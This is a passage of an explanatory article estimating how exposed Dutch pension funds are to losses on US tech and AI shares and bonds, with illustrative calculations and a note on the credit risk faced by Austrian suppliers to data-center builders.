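Allianz Trade's Johan Geeroms told Analist.nl that Dutch pension funds invest hundreds of billions around the world and are heavily exposed to the US technology sector. Geeroms warned that funds relying only on balance sheets and credit ratings could suffer when the market starts to price in the commitments, but did not claim that pensions were in immediate danger.

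The article gives no figure for how much US tech debt, or how many US tech shares, Dutch pension funds own. ECB data offer a rough guide for shares. US tech and AI companies make up 16 to 26 percent of the shares held by euro-area non-banks, which include pension funds. A €100 billion pension fund with 30 percent of its money in shares, and with share holdings typical of that group, would own €4.8 billion to €7.8 billion of these companies' shares. If those shares fell by 30 percent, the fund would lose 1.4 to 2.3 percent of its total assets.

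Its loss on tech bonds would probably be much smaller. If it held €2 billion of them with a duration of 8, and spreads widened by one percentage point, it would lose €160 million, or 0.16 percent of its assets. The claim about Dutch pensions is therefore plausible, but mostly because of potential losses on shares, while the study behind the claim is about bonds.

Austrian companies that own few American bonds would be more likely to suffer from canceled orders and unpaid bills. Even the insured manufacturer of cooling equipment in the earlier example would lose up to $500,000 if the data-center builder failed. The builder could fail even while Microsoft and Alphabet paid all their debts. Models of eight large US companies can't show how many Austrian suppliers face such losses, or how much their customers owe them.
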